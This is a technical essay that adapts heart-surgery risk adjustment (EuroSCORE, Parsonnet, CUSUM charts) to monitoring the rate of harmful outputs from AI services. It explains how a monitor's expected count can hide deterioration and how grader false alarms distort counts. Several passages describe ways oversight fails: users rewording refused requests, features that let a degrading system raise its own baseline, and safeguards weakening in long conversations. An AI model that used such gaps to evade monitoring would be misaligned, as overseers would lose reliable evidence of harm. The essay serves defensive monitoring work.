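# Predicting the harm risk of each AI request as a baseline for risk-adjusted monitoring

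## Case mix and the surgical risk scores built to adjust for it

Risk adjustment means judging a service by its results while allowing for how difficult its cases were. Heart surgeons needed it early, because a surgeon who operates on frail patients will have more patients die than an equally good surgeon who operates on healthy ones. Anyone who counts an AI service's harmful answers has the same problem, because the count depends on what people ask as well as how the system behaves.

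Suppose a service answers a million requests a month. Ordinary requests end in harm 2 times per 100,000, and risky ones, say those that involve weapons or self-harm, end in harm 200 times per 100,000. The risky share of traffic rises from 1% in the first month to 2% in the second, and nothing else changes.

| Kind of request | Harms per 100,000 | Requests, month 1 | Harms, month 1 | Requests, month 2 | Harms, month 2 |
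|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 990,000 | 19.8 | 980,000 | 19.6 |
| Risky | 200 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 20,000 | 40.0 |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 39.8 | 1,000,000 | 59.6 |

The overall rate rises by half, from 3.98 to 5.96 per 100,000, although neither kind of request has become more likely to end in harm. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because a count of about 40 normally varies by about six from month to month, and this one rose by 20. Someone who watches only the total will wrongly conclude that the system got worse.

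The opposite mistake, missing a real deterioration, is probably more dangerous. Suppose that in a third month the risky share falls back from 2% to 1%, but the system deteriorates and the two harm rates rise to 3 and 300 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 5.97 per 100,000, almost the same as the month before, so nobody investigates even though every kind of request is 50% more likely to end in harm.

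A *request* is one user turn together with the conversation before it, to which the system gives one response. A *harmful output* is a response that a stated *grader*, either a person or another model, judges to meet a fixed written definition of harm. *Case mix* is the make-up of the requests by features that affect risk, which in the example is just the split between ordinary and risky requests. The *reference system* is the model version, with its safeguards, whose performance over a stated period sets the standard. The *predicted risk* of a request, written p, is the probability that the reference system answers it with a harmful output. In the example, p is 0.00002 for an ordinary request and 0.002 for a risky one. The *expected* count of harmful outputs, E, is the sum of p over all the month's requests. The *observed* count, O, is the number of harmful outputs the grader finds among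 them.

In the second month, E is 980,000 × 0.00002 + 20,000 × 0.002, or 59.6, so an observed count of 60 is unremarkable. In the third month, E drops to 39.8 while O stays near 60, and the ratio of about 1.5 shows the deterioration that the overall rate hid. Real traffic does not arrive in two labelled kinds, so the method depends on estimating a believable p for each request, as surgeons had to do for each patient.

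### How surgeons put a number on risk

Roques, Nashef and colleagues (1999), in *Risk factors and outcome in European cardiac surgery*, recorded the outcomes of 19,030 adults who had heart operations in 128 European hospitals in late 1995. Among patients who had only coronary bypass surgery (grafting new vessels around blocked heart arteries), 3.4% died, compared with 0.4% of those who had no identifiable risk factor. For aortic valve operations, the two figures were 6% and 1.1%. Two equally skilled hospitals could therefore have raw death rates that differ several-fold because they treat different patients.

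According to Roques and colleagues, high-risk patients are the ones for whom heart surgery has the largest advantage over medical treatment. A surgeon who turns them away to lower the death rate is therefore doing a worse job. For this reason, Roques and colleagues call it fallacious to defend raw death rates by arguing that choosing patients wisely is part of a surgeon's job and that the rate should reflect it.

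One of the earliest remedies was the Parsonnet score. Parsonnet, Dean and Bernstein (1989), in *A Method of Uniform Stratification of Risk for Evaluating the Results*, took 3,500 consecutive operations, tested candidate factors against death, and kept 14 that any hospital could record objectively, including age, sex, diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney function. Each factor carries points, and the total gives a predicted chance of death within 30 days. They then tested the score on 1,332 further operations, sorting patients into five risk bands from "good" (0–4%) to "extremely high" (20% or more).

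Predicted and observed deaths correlated at 0.99 in that trial, but correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise together. A score that doubled every patient's true risk would still correlate perfectly with the deaths. It would lack *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match the frequencies that follow. A separate property, *discrimination*, is how well a score ranks the patients who die above those who survive. The Parsonnet score's calibration did not last. According to the review *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, the score's data came from 1982 to 1987, and it lost accuracy as treatment advanced. Another review, *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, dates the mismatch to almost immediately after the score's introduction. If so, ageing data cannot be the whole explanation.

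*European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 1999) presents a risk score derived from the 1995 database. For that database, Roques and colleagues collected 97 possible risk factors for each patient, had two operators enter every form independently, and excluded four hospitals whose records were not at least 99% accurate and complete.

The team began by asking a panel of surgeons which factors were objective, credible, available and hard to falsify. They split the patients at random, using 13,302 to build the score and 1,497 to test it. The model was a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of death as a weighted sum of the factors. (The odds are p/(1−p), so a 20% risk is odds of 0.25.) They started with every factor that had even a weak association with death and was present in at least 2% of patients, then removed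 the weakest factors one at a time. They also dropped two factors that did predict death, urgent operation and chronic heart failure, because these were "liable to distortion". If surgeons are judged against a prediction, they can raise it through any factor that depends on their own judgement.

Nashef and colleagues kept seventeen factors: nine about the patient, four about the state of the heart and four about the operation. They converted the regression weights into whole-number points, and a clinician reads the total as an approximate percentage risk of death. For example, a 72-year-old woman who has had heart surgery before and now needs a single valve replaced scores 9 points, so her predicted risk is about 9%. She gets 3 points for age (one for each five years, or part of five years, over 60), 1 for being female, 3 for the earlier operation and 2 because the procedure is something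 other than a bypass alone.

Across all 14,799 patients the score gave these results:

| EuroSCORE | Patients | Deaths | Observed mortality, 95% limits | Expected mortality, 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4,529 | 36 | 0.56–1.10% | 1.27–1.29% |
| 3–5 | 5,977 | 182 | 2.62–3.51% | 2.90–2.94% |
| 6 or more | 4,293 | 480 | 10.25–12.16% | 10.93–11.54% |
| All | 14,799 | 698 | 4.37–5.06% | 4.72–4.95% |

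Observed and expected deaths do not overlap in the low-risk group, although Nashef and colleagues describe the overlap as very good in all three groups. The score implied about 58 deaths in the low-risk group and 36 patients died, so it already over-predicted deaths among the safest patients by about 60% when it was published. This error is hard to see in the total because the other groups are larger. The comparison is also a lenient test, since the great majority of these patients were also used to set the score's points.

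The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 in the 1,497 patients held back for testing and 0.79 in the sample used to build the score. This area, the standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A goodness-of-fit test found no significant miscalibration, but at the overall death rate the test sample would contain only about 70 deaths, too few for the test to reveal much.

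### From points to probabilities

Adding points was a concession to the bedside. EuroSCORE, the group that maintains the score, recounts in its own history that it published the full logistic equation in 2003, once most hospitals had computers that could work it out. The equation is

p = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x records a risk factor as 1 if present and 0 if absent, except for age, whose x increases with each year. Each β is the weight of that factor, and β₀ sets the risk for a patient whose only problem is the heart condition.

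The two versions combine risk factors differently. In the additive score, an earlier heart operation adds 3 percentage points to anyone's risk. In the logistic model, it multiplies the odds, by 2.6 according to Roques and colleagues. For a patient whose risk is otherwise 1%, the logistic model gives 2.6% and the additive score gives 4%. For a patient whose risk is otherwise 20%, they give 39% and 23%. The additive score should therefore overstate the risk for fairly safe patients and understate it for very sick ones. *Logistic versus additive EuroSCORE*, a comparison on 2,426 patients, found roughly this pattern. The additive score over-predicted deaths at medium risk and under-predicted them at very high risk, while the logistic version did neither.

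The difference between a logistic model and a points score matters more when risks are smaller and risk factors are stronger. Suppose an ordinary request has a risk of 2 per 100,000, and each of two features raises it tenfold, to 20. A logistic model gives a request with both features a risk of almost 200 per 100,000. A points score adds the two increases of 18 to the original 2, giving 38. Whether the features of real requests multiply risk in this way is an empirical question, but a points score can't represent this if they do.

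### Why EuroSCORE II replaced it

By the late 2000s, surgeons in many countries were reporting fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) collected data on 22,381 operations at 154 hospitals in 43 countries over twelve weeks of 2010 and applied the old scores to them. In total, 3.9% of the patients died. The additive score had predicted an overall death rate of 5.8%, and the logistic score, despite its better mathematical form, was further off at 7.57%.

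Both versions still ranked patients by risk as well as ever, with areas under the curve of 0.79, but the risks they predicted were too high. This may not matter much to a surgeon comparing two patients, but it makes the scores unusable for monitoring, because E is the sum of the predicted risks and so is too high as well. In 2010, a hospital with an average mix of patients could have had a death rate of 5.85%, one and a half times the 3.9% of its contemporaries, and still have matched the additive score's prediction almost exactly.

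Nashef and colleagues refitted the model on 16,828 of the new patients. Their version uses 18 factors, most of them from the 1999 model, with finer grades for kidney function, urgency, and the number of major procedures combined in the operation. They dropped one old factor, repair of a septum (the wall between the heart's chambers) that had ruptured after a heart attack. It added 4 points in 1999, the most for any single condition, but the 2010 data contained only two such operations and both patients lived, which left no basis for estimating a weight.

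For the 72-year-old woman with a failing valve, the published coefficients give z = −3.61 and a risk of 2.6% if her kidneys and everything else are normal. The additive score gave 9%. Of the 5,553 patients held out for testing, 232 (4.18%) died, compared with the model's prediction of about 219 (3.95%). The area under the curve was 0.81.

Nashef and colleagues credit better surgery for the fall in mortality between 1995 and 2010. Their argument is good, since the patients of 2010 were older and sicker than those of 1995 and fewer of them died. EuroSCORE goes further in its history. It attributes the improvement to better measurement of results and says the gains were largest in the countries and hospitals that monitored most closely, but it offers no comparison there that would rule out other causes. The hospitals also volunteered, and Nashef and colleagues concede that those able to supply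 good data may have better outcomes, so some of the fall could come from a different set of hospitals. An O/E ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that this group of patients did better than the old standard implies.

EuroSCORE II will also be replaced. A third version is already in development, and the stated reason is "calibration drift". CTSNet's *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* describes a recent refit on 45,016 bypass operations in the Netherlands, tested on 16,374 operations in Sweden. Compared with the refitted model, the original EuroSCORE II tended to predict too few deaths among high-risk patients. Part of that gap may arise because EuroSCORE II predicts death in hospital, while the refit counts deaths up to 120 days.

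The review *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* (Woodall, Fogel and Steiner, 2015) recommends updating risk models periodically for this reason, and notes that the choice of baseline period is usually somewhat arbitrary. However, *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) points out that when a standard is continually updated with new results, a slow deterioration can become part of the standard.

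### One hospital's surgeons, before and after adjustment

The paper by Steiner and colleagues contains the clearest demonstration of what adjustment does. It uses the records of 6,994 heart operations performed at a single UK centre between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 461 patients (6.6%) died. The centre had done no formal monitoring in those years, so the researchers simulated it retrospectively. They used 1992 and 1993, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, as the reference period and started the simulated monitoring in 1994.

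They did not read the Parsonnet score off as a percentage. They fitted a logistic regression to the reference period and found that, once the Parsonnet score was in the model, no other variable earned a place. The result was

log(p/(1−p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

Steiner and colleagues print the slope as 0.77, almost certainly a misprint for 0.077. With a slope of 0.77, a patient with a score of 10 would have a 98% chance of dying. With 0.077, the formula gives the range they report, from 2.5% for a score of zero to 86% for a score of 71, the highest in the group.

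Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by 1.08, so ten points slightly more than double them. A score of 20 means a 10.5% risk of death, about half the 20% you would get by reading the score as a percentage. The centre could therefore use a score built in New Jersey in the 1980s to rank its patients, and correct the level of predicted risk by fitting two numbers, which is about as many as can be reliably estimated from 143 deaths.

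A model that is linear in the Parsonnet score may be too simple. In *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same operations and let the score's effect vary with the patient's age, which it appeared to do. When monitoring was set to detect a 50% increase in the odds of death, their model raised an alarm at operation 1,572, only slightly before the linear model did at operation 1,584. Nobody knows whether either alarm reflected a real change, so it is hard to call the earlier alarm an improvement.

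Steiner and colleagues then followed individual surgeons with CUSUM charts, which keep a running total of scores from each operation and signal when the total passes a limit. They drew each chart twice, once as if every patient had the same risk and once using each patient's fitted risk.

Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died. On the unadjusted chart, the trainees looked substantially better than their peers, with a signal of improvement around March 1995. A hospital that believed this chart would have looked for what the trainees were doing differently so that others could copy it. The signal disappeared when the chart was adjusted using the fitted risks. The trainees were doing about as well as expected given their patients, 22% of whom had a Parsonnet score of zero. For an experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994. This signal also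 disappeared after adjustment, because the surgeon had been taking the harder cases.

To test the conclusions from the adjusted chart, the paper resampled the 2,218 reference operations 1,000 times, refitting the model and redrawing the charts each time. The conclusion about the trainees held even in unfavourable resamples. The conclusion about the experienced surgeon was less certain, because the upper end of the resampled range briefly crossed the limit in the middle of 1995. The reference period also covers all the centre's surgeons, so anyone already operating there in 1992 helped to set the standard for the later years. The adjusted chart can therefore show that a surgeon's results are in line with the centre's own past, but not that those past results were good.

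A score recorded before the operation cannot correct one bias in the comparison. When serious trouble arose during a trainee's operation, a consultant took over and the centre attributed the case to the consultant. Some of the cases most likely to end in death therefore moved from the trainees' record to the consultants' after the risk had been assessed. An AI service would create the same bias if it handed a conversation to a different model partway through when a safeguard fired, unless it fixed in advance which system each request counts against.

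### Where AI requests differ from operations

At the rate in the two-group example, 3.98 per 100,000, harmful outputs are between 1,000 and 1,700 times rarer than deaths in these surgical data. The UK centre recorded 143 deaths in 2,218 operations. An operator would need about 3.6 million requests to see as many harmful outputs, and about 17.5 million to match the 698 deaths behind the 1999 table. A large service may well have that much traffic, but it will struggle to judge every response carefully.

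EuroSCORE's error in low-risk cases also matters more when harm is rare. The 1999 score over-predicted deaths by about 60% in the lowest-risk group, which hardly affected the total because few of the deaths happened there. In the first month of the example, ordinary requests account for half of all the harm. The same error on those requests alone would raise E from 39.8 to about 52, and the system could get 30% worse before O reached E.

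One big advantage an AI operator has over a surgeon is that it can send the same prompt to the same system many times and count how often the response is harmful. A surgeon operates on a patient once and learns only whether the patient lived or died. If the operator has kept the old model version and its safeguards, it can also run this month's requests through last year's reference system. A hospital can't test how its 2010 patients would have fared under its 1995 surgeons, which is why the argument over what had improved was so hard to settle.

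Harmful output is harder to define than death, and even death can be counted in several ways. Nashef and colleagues had to choose between death in hospital, death within 30 days and death within 90. In the hospitals that could report both in-hospital and 30-day deaths, counting a patient who died either in hospital or within 30 days raised mortality from about 4.0% to 4.6%. They chose death in the hospital where the operation took place, largely because only about half of the patients had a known status at 30 days. Whether an output is harmful depends entirely on a grader's judgement. A grader that wrongly flags 4 harmless responses in every 100,000 would double the count in the first month of the example. Replacing that grader with a stricter one would change O even if the system and the users stayed the same.

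Finally, users adapt to the system's responses. Surgical case mix also changes, because referral patterns shift and surgeons have some say in whom they accept, but patients do not change their anatomy in response to earlier operations. A user who meets a refusal can reword the request and tell other people which wording worked. The reworded request may look ordinary in every feature the risk model records, so the model assigns it a risk of something like 2 per 100,000 when the true figure is far higher, and O rises above E. Steiner and colleagues advise adding an unrecorded risk factor to the model when it consistently explains such a gap. That is sound advice for lung disease, but when users adapt, the new factor may describe wording they have since changed. Testing a saved copy of the reference system on the reworded requests can at least help identify the cause. If the copy fails as often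 as the current system does, the requests have changed, and if it fails less often, the system has got worse.

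## What the model predicts: a harmful output, not a harmful prompt

A surgical risk score predicts death, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The AI equivalent predicts a harmful output, and it is easy to swap this by accident for something more convenient to measure, such as how alarming the prompt looks or how often an automated grader raises a flag. In symbols, the predicted risk of a request is

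p(x) = P(harmful output | features x, reference system)

where x is whatever the operator records about a request before the system responds, such as its language or the length of the conversation so far. Nothing about the response may enter x. If x recorded whether the system refused, a system that stopped refusing would raise its own expected count, much as surgeons could have raised theirs by labelling more operations urgent.

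The same x can lead to a harmful output or a harmless one, for two reasons. First, a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour, and reports that this probability is small but above zero for many prompts. Second, many different prompts share the same x. The predicted risk p(x) is the average of their elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

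Suppose 10,000 requests have identical features. For 9,990 of them the system never produces a harmful output, and for the other ten it does so 2% of the time. Then p(x) is 10 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 2 per 100,000. No individual request has that risk, but it is the correct average for the group, which is all an expected count needs. If users start sending twenty of the risky requests per 10,000 instead of ten, p(x) stays at 2 per 100,000 while the true rate rises to 4, and O rises above E, just as it does when users reword refused requests.

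The average rate for a category of harm is even cruder, and it can mislead because it counts responses that have nothing to do with that category. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how often ChatGPT misbehaved in each of 20 categories. For the GPT-5.4 model, the rate for extremist content was 4.6 per 100,000 responses, including responses on unrelated topics such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one request in 1,000 touched on extremism and all the harm came from those requests, the risk of such a request would be 4.6%, a thousand times the published rate.

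### Dangerous prompts and dangerous responses

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares the harmfulness of prompts with that of the responses they receive. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering four kinds of harm (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, from safe to high. GPT-5.1 answered 961 of them and the older GPT-4 answered 289, with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated each response on the same scale, independently of its prompt. By these ratings, 61% of responses were less harmful than their prompts, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful.

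The 36% sounds worse than it is. Of those 447 responses, 364 were safe answers to safe prompts, and only 83 matched the severity of a harmful prompt. Regrouping the published counts by what the prompt looked like gives something closer to a risk:

| Prompt | Number | Harmful responses | Responses of medium or high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 396 | 32 (8.1%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| Harmful | 854 | 109 (12.8%) | 43 (5.0%) |

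A harmful prompt was only 1.6 times as likely as a safe one to get a harmful response. It was nearly seven times as likely to get a response of medium or high severity, although that estimate is based on only three such responses to safe prompts. How well the prompt predicts harm therefore depends a lot on how severe a response must be to count as harmful. An operator who reviewed only the responses to harmful prompts would have read 854 responses to find 109 harmful ones, and would have missed the other 32.

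These percentages are useful for comparing rows, but none of them can serve as p for real traffic. The annotators wrote their prompts to cover the severity scale, so the safe ones are probably much closer to violence or sex than a typical request is, and a deployed service would normally have its filters on.

One of the study's prompts asked how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting. Annotators gave it the highest severity rating, and GPT-4 refused. If the reference system always refuses such requests, their p is zero, however frightening they look. An operator who used a prompt risk score of 0.95 in place of p would add 950 to E for every 1,000 of these requests. The system could then start complying with hundreds of them while O stayed below E, whereas with p near zero the first few failures would stand out.

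The other prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an instrument of torture in early modern Europe, and annotators rated it safe. The model's reply described crushed fingers and broken bones, which they rated as violence of medium severity. That rating is open to doubt, since a museum label might well contain the same details. But the output is harmful under that written definition, so a harmless-looking request like this one needs a p above zero.

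A neutrally worded request can be riskier than a malicious-sounding version of the same request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the malicious-sounding one. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to keep its output safe rather than to judge the user's intent, declined to give the details even for the neutral version. These are single responses, so they give no probabilities, but they suggest that the neutral version was the riskier of the two under o3 and that its risk was lower under GPT-5.

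Risk therefore depends on both the request and the system. Hu and colleagues also gave 600 public prompts to six models and had a GPT-5 grader label the results. Grok-4 responded harmfully to 27.0% of the harmful prompts and 14.0% of the safe ones, while gpt-oss-120b responded harmfully to 7.4% and 8.6%. The higher rate on safe prompts for gpt-oss-120b may be partly because the grader counted some faithful historical answers as violence. Prompt risk scores can still be useful inputs to a model of p, provided the model learns from outcomes how much weight to give them.

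### One turn or a whole conversation

The choice of unit can change a rate several-fold. OpenAI estimates, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, that about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harmful outputs, which these figures don't measure, also have different rates per response and per conversation. If each response in a 40-turn conversation has a risk of 2 per 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − 0.00002)^40, or about 80 per 100,000. The real figure may be higher for long conversations, because safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

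Predicting one risk for a whole conversation is awkward because its length is unknown at the start and depends partly on the system. A refusal may end a conversation that a compliant answer would have prolonged. Assigning a risk to each turn and including the history in x is cleaner. Williams and colleagues also count by turn. Their grader labels only the final response, using the earlier conversation as context, and they report rates per 100,000 turns.

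Counting by turn is a problem because harmful outputs cluster within conversations. A user who gets one harmful answer may ask ten follow-up questions, and ten harmful replies to one user are much weaker evidence of a deterioration than ten harmful replies to ten different users. One remedy is to count only the first harmful output in each conversation and drop all later turns from both O and E. The count then ignores how long the harm went on, which matters if the operator cares about that user.

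Some harm also builds up gradually. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A grader who can read the earlier turns will catch some of these cases, such as a reply that encourages a lonely user to depend on the chatbot. But if no single response meets the definition of harm even in context, the per-turn count is zero, however harmful the conversation is as a whole. To monitor that kind of harm, an operator needs a separate measure for conversations, with its own definition and its own E.

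Grader accuracy also has to be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, found that a model judge caught only about 20% of known failure patterns. It also warns that a per-pattern figure can't be put directly into a formula for the per-turn rate.

### Which system sets the standard

The meaning of O/E depends on which reference system the operator chose. The production rates of hateful output that Williams and colleagues report show how much this choice can matter. Per 100,000 turns, they found rates of 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate is 2.2 times that of GPT-5.2, 3.4 times that of GPT-5, about the same as that of GPT-5.1, and 1.7 times the simple average of the three earlier models. These are raw rates, so changes in what users asked may account for some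 of the differences.

If the reference is the same model version at an earlier date, a departure from E points to a change around the model, such as new standing instructions from the operator, a weakened filter or a different grader. It could also reflect a change in the requests that the features miss. This comparison is informative because, for the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between neighbouring versions, although the biggest changes came between versions. They caution that updates to the operator's instructions confound the comparison. A description of a reference system therefore needs dates and a list of safeguards as well as a model name.

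If the reference is the previous version, a departure from E measures the effect of the release and whatever else changed with it, which is what an operator wants to know when deciding whether to roll the release back. But a reference that changes with every release hides slow deterioration. Seven releases that each raise risk by 10% nearly double it, although no single comparison shows a ratio above 1.1.

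A pooled standard averages over several versions or periods, as EuroSCORE averaged over many hospitals. Pooling provides more harmful outputs to learn from, and one unusual version can't distort the standard much. But a departure from E then shows only that the current system differs from the recent average. The operator also can't rerun an average on new requests the way it can rerun a saved model.

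The best way to detect deterioration is probably to compare each release with one saved version, kept as a fixed standard, and secondarily with the previous version. The fixed standard will eventually need replacing, because users will send kinds of requests it never handled. The operator should announce the replacement date and report both ratios for a while.

### What a grader's flags count

The grader named in the definition of harm should be the most careful one available, for example trained annotators who discuss their disagreements. No operator can afford to have them read a million responses a month, so a cheaper model usually reads the traffic and raises flags. The chance of a flag is not p. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out for AI judges in general, it mixes correct flags with false alarms:

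P(flag) = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it doesn't flag. Suppose 4 outputs per 100,000 are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of them and raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs. Its sensitivity is then 90% and its specificity is 99.99%, which most people would consider excellent.

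| Per 100,000 outputs | Truly harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 4 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Harm doubles | 8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 17.2 |

Only about 26% of the flags in a normal month are correct. When real harm doubles, flags rise by only about 26%, because the number of false alarms stays the same. A small change in the grader's error rate can have a larger effect. If a new model version writes longer explanations and the false alarm rate goes from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000, flags rise by 37% even though there is no more real harm than before.

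A risk model trained on flags also learns from the false alarms, which add about 10 per 100,000 to the predicted risk of every request. An ordinary request with a true risk of 2 per 100,000 gets a prediction of 11.8, and a risky one with a true risk of 200 gets 190. The predicted difference is about sixteenfold instead of a hundredfold, so the model will under-adjust when the case mix changes.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula above for p:

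p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 13.6 flags per 100,000, the formula correctly returns 4 harms per 100,000. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator, Youden's J, because the estimate becomes unstable when J is small. Even with J at 0.90 here, the correction is fragile because harm is so rare. If the true false alarm rate is 1.2 per 10,000 and the operator believes it is 1, the formula returns 6.2 harms per 100,000 instead of 4. A random sample of 5,000 hand-labelled responses is too small to show which rate is right, since on average it would contain about half a false alarm.

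Comparing versions is harder still, because a grader's error rates may differ between models. Fiedler tested this with AI judges marking exam answers by two models. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one case, correcting both models' results with the same error rates ranked the weaker model higher, with apparent confidence. An operator that applies error rates measured on last year's model to this year's could make the same mistake.

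At these rates it is better to have people read the flags. A million responses produce about 136 flags, of which 36 are real. Once reviewers remove the false alarms, the count doubles when harm doubles. The count still omits the four harms that the grader missed, which are somewhere among the nearly one million unflagged responses. If reviewers checked the flags from the reference period in the same way and the grader's sensitivity has not changed, these misses lower O and E by the same proportion and cancel in the ratio.

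Sensitivity may be much worse than 90%, though. In part of the data behind *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing, and the paper rightly concludes that a near-zero flag rate from a weak judge is very weak evidence about the true rate. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader against their human labels. It caught 92% of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48% (70 of 146) on responses, where it also raised 233 false alarms among 4,854 harmless labels. That false alarm rate of 4.8% is nearly 500 times the rate in the example above. Ordinary traffic should be easier to grade than prompts written to probe the boundaries of harm, but an operator shouldn't assume that a grader that works on prompts will also work on responses.

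### Weighting by severity

So far a harmful output is a harmful output, whether it is an insult or instructions for a weapon. *Expected harm* multiplies the probability of each kind of harm by a severity weight and adds up the results:

H(x) = s₁p₁(x) + s₂p₂(x) + …

Here p₁(x) is the predicted risk of the first kind of harm, s₁ is its severity, and so on. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, to mean severity weighted by how likely someone is to carry out the threat once they have the response. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly rates the likelihood that a particular user comes to harm and the severity of that harm, each from 1 to 7. Both likelihoods concern events after the output, so an operator who wants them in H(x) should include them in the severity weight, not in p.

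H is useful because it changes when failures become milder or more serious, even if their frequency stays the same. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version. A plain count of unsafe responses would miss this difference in severity. H also gives the operator one figure to watch. With twenty separate monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the tests were independent.

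A drawback of expected harm is that it depends on how the operator weights each kind of harm. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rate of hateful output rose by 21.2 per 100,000 turns, from 17.8 to 39.0, while the rate of assistance with violent wrongdoing fell by 9.0, from 24.9 to 15.9. Expected harm from these two kinds fell if the operator considers violent assistance more than about 2.4 times as bad as hateful output, and rose if the operator uses a smaller factor. This factor can't be derived from the data, and anyone who picks it after seeing the results can choose whether harm appears to have risen or fallen.

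Large weights also make the total noisy. With 38 mild harms of weight 1 and 2 severe harms of weight 100 expected each month, the unweighted count of 40 varies by about 16% from month to month through chance alone. The weighted total of 238 varies by about 59%, because it depends almost entirely on whether one, two or three severe harms occur. Even a doubling of severe harm could therefore be mistaken for chance variation.

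Separate models for each kind of harm avoid the argument about weights and show what went wrong, but the rarest kinds may have too few cases to fit a model. A workable compromise is to group kinds with similar causes and severity, fit one model of p per group, and calculate H from the results. The operator can then change the weights without refitting anything. With a model fitted directly to H, the operator can't tell which kind of harm increased.

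## Task type, language, user history and prompt risk scores as features

A feature's value must be fixed before the monitored AI system acts, just as surgeons assess a patient's risk before the first incision and don't revise it for what happens during the operation. The system consists of the model, its filters and the operator's standing instructions, so a filter's decision to block a prompt counts as an action of the system. An operator may compute a feature later, for example by classifying last month's prompts today, as long as the classifier reads only what existed before the response.

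EuroSCORE's designers dropped factors that surgeons could distort. According to Steiner and colleagues, the Parsonnet score omits lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries for the same reason. An AI operator could likewise distort its expected count if its staff decide case by case which requests to label "high risk".

### Present on admission or acquired in hospital

The timing rule is hard to apply to hospital records because a list of diagnoses doesn't show when each one began. Kidney failure may be the reason a patient was at risk, or the result of a badly managed operation. American hospitals therefore attach a present-on-admission indicator to each diagnosis. HCUP's *Examination of POA Coding* (2015), a document from the US government's hospital data project, explains that the indicator separates comorbidities, which patients arrive with, from complications,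 which first occur during the stay. Only comorbidities belong in a risk model. If the model also includes complications, it predicts more deaths for a hospital that causes more kidney failure, and the extra deaths look normal.

Dalton, Glance and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Present-on-admission Indicators on Risk-adjusted Hospital Mortality Measurement*, tested how much the timing of diagnosis and procedure codes matters. Using 24 million Californian hospital records, they fitted one model to conditions present on admission and procedures up to and including the main one, and another to every code regardless of timing. The all-codes model discriminated better, with an area under the curve of 0.981 compared with 0.958, but it is worse for judging hospitals because some of its extra accuracy probably comes from complications that the hospitals caused. The two models' observed-to-expected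 (O/E) mortality ratios agreed to within 20% for 89% of hospitals, short of the 95% that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

Pine (2009) warns that inaccurate indicators distort risk-adjusted results and describes screens for finding them. An AI operator should likewise check a sample of its features against the raw logs to make sure that none contain information from the response.

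*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a model to estimate safety risk from the first 5 to 15 tokens (word fragments) of a response, so that an operator can stop a dangerous answer early. The score is sensible for that purpose, but as a feature in a risk model it would raise E whenever the system stopped refusing, no matter how well calibrated it was.

### What the system wrote earlier in the conversation

Every request after the first comes with the system's own earlier responses. For the current turn, these responses resemble conditions present on admission, because the system has to deal with the conversation as it stands, but for the conversation as a whole they are complications.

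Suppose a system's next response after a partly compliant answer is harmful 500 times per 100,000, compared with 5 times otherwise. In the reference period, 1% of requests follow a partly compliant answer, so the overall rate is about 10 per 100,000. A new version gives such answers three times as often, which raises the rate to about 20. If the risk model has a feature for partly compliant earlier answers, the expected rate E also rises to 20 and O/E stays at 1. Without the feature, E stays at 10 and O/E rises to 2.

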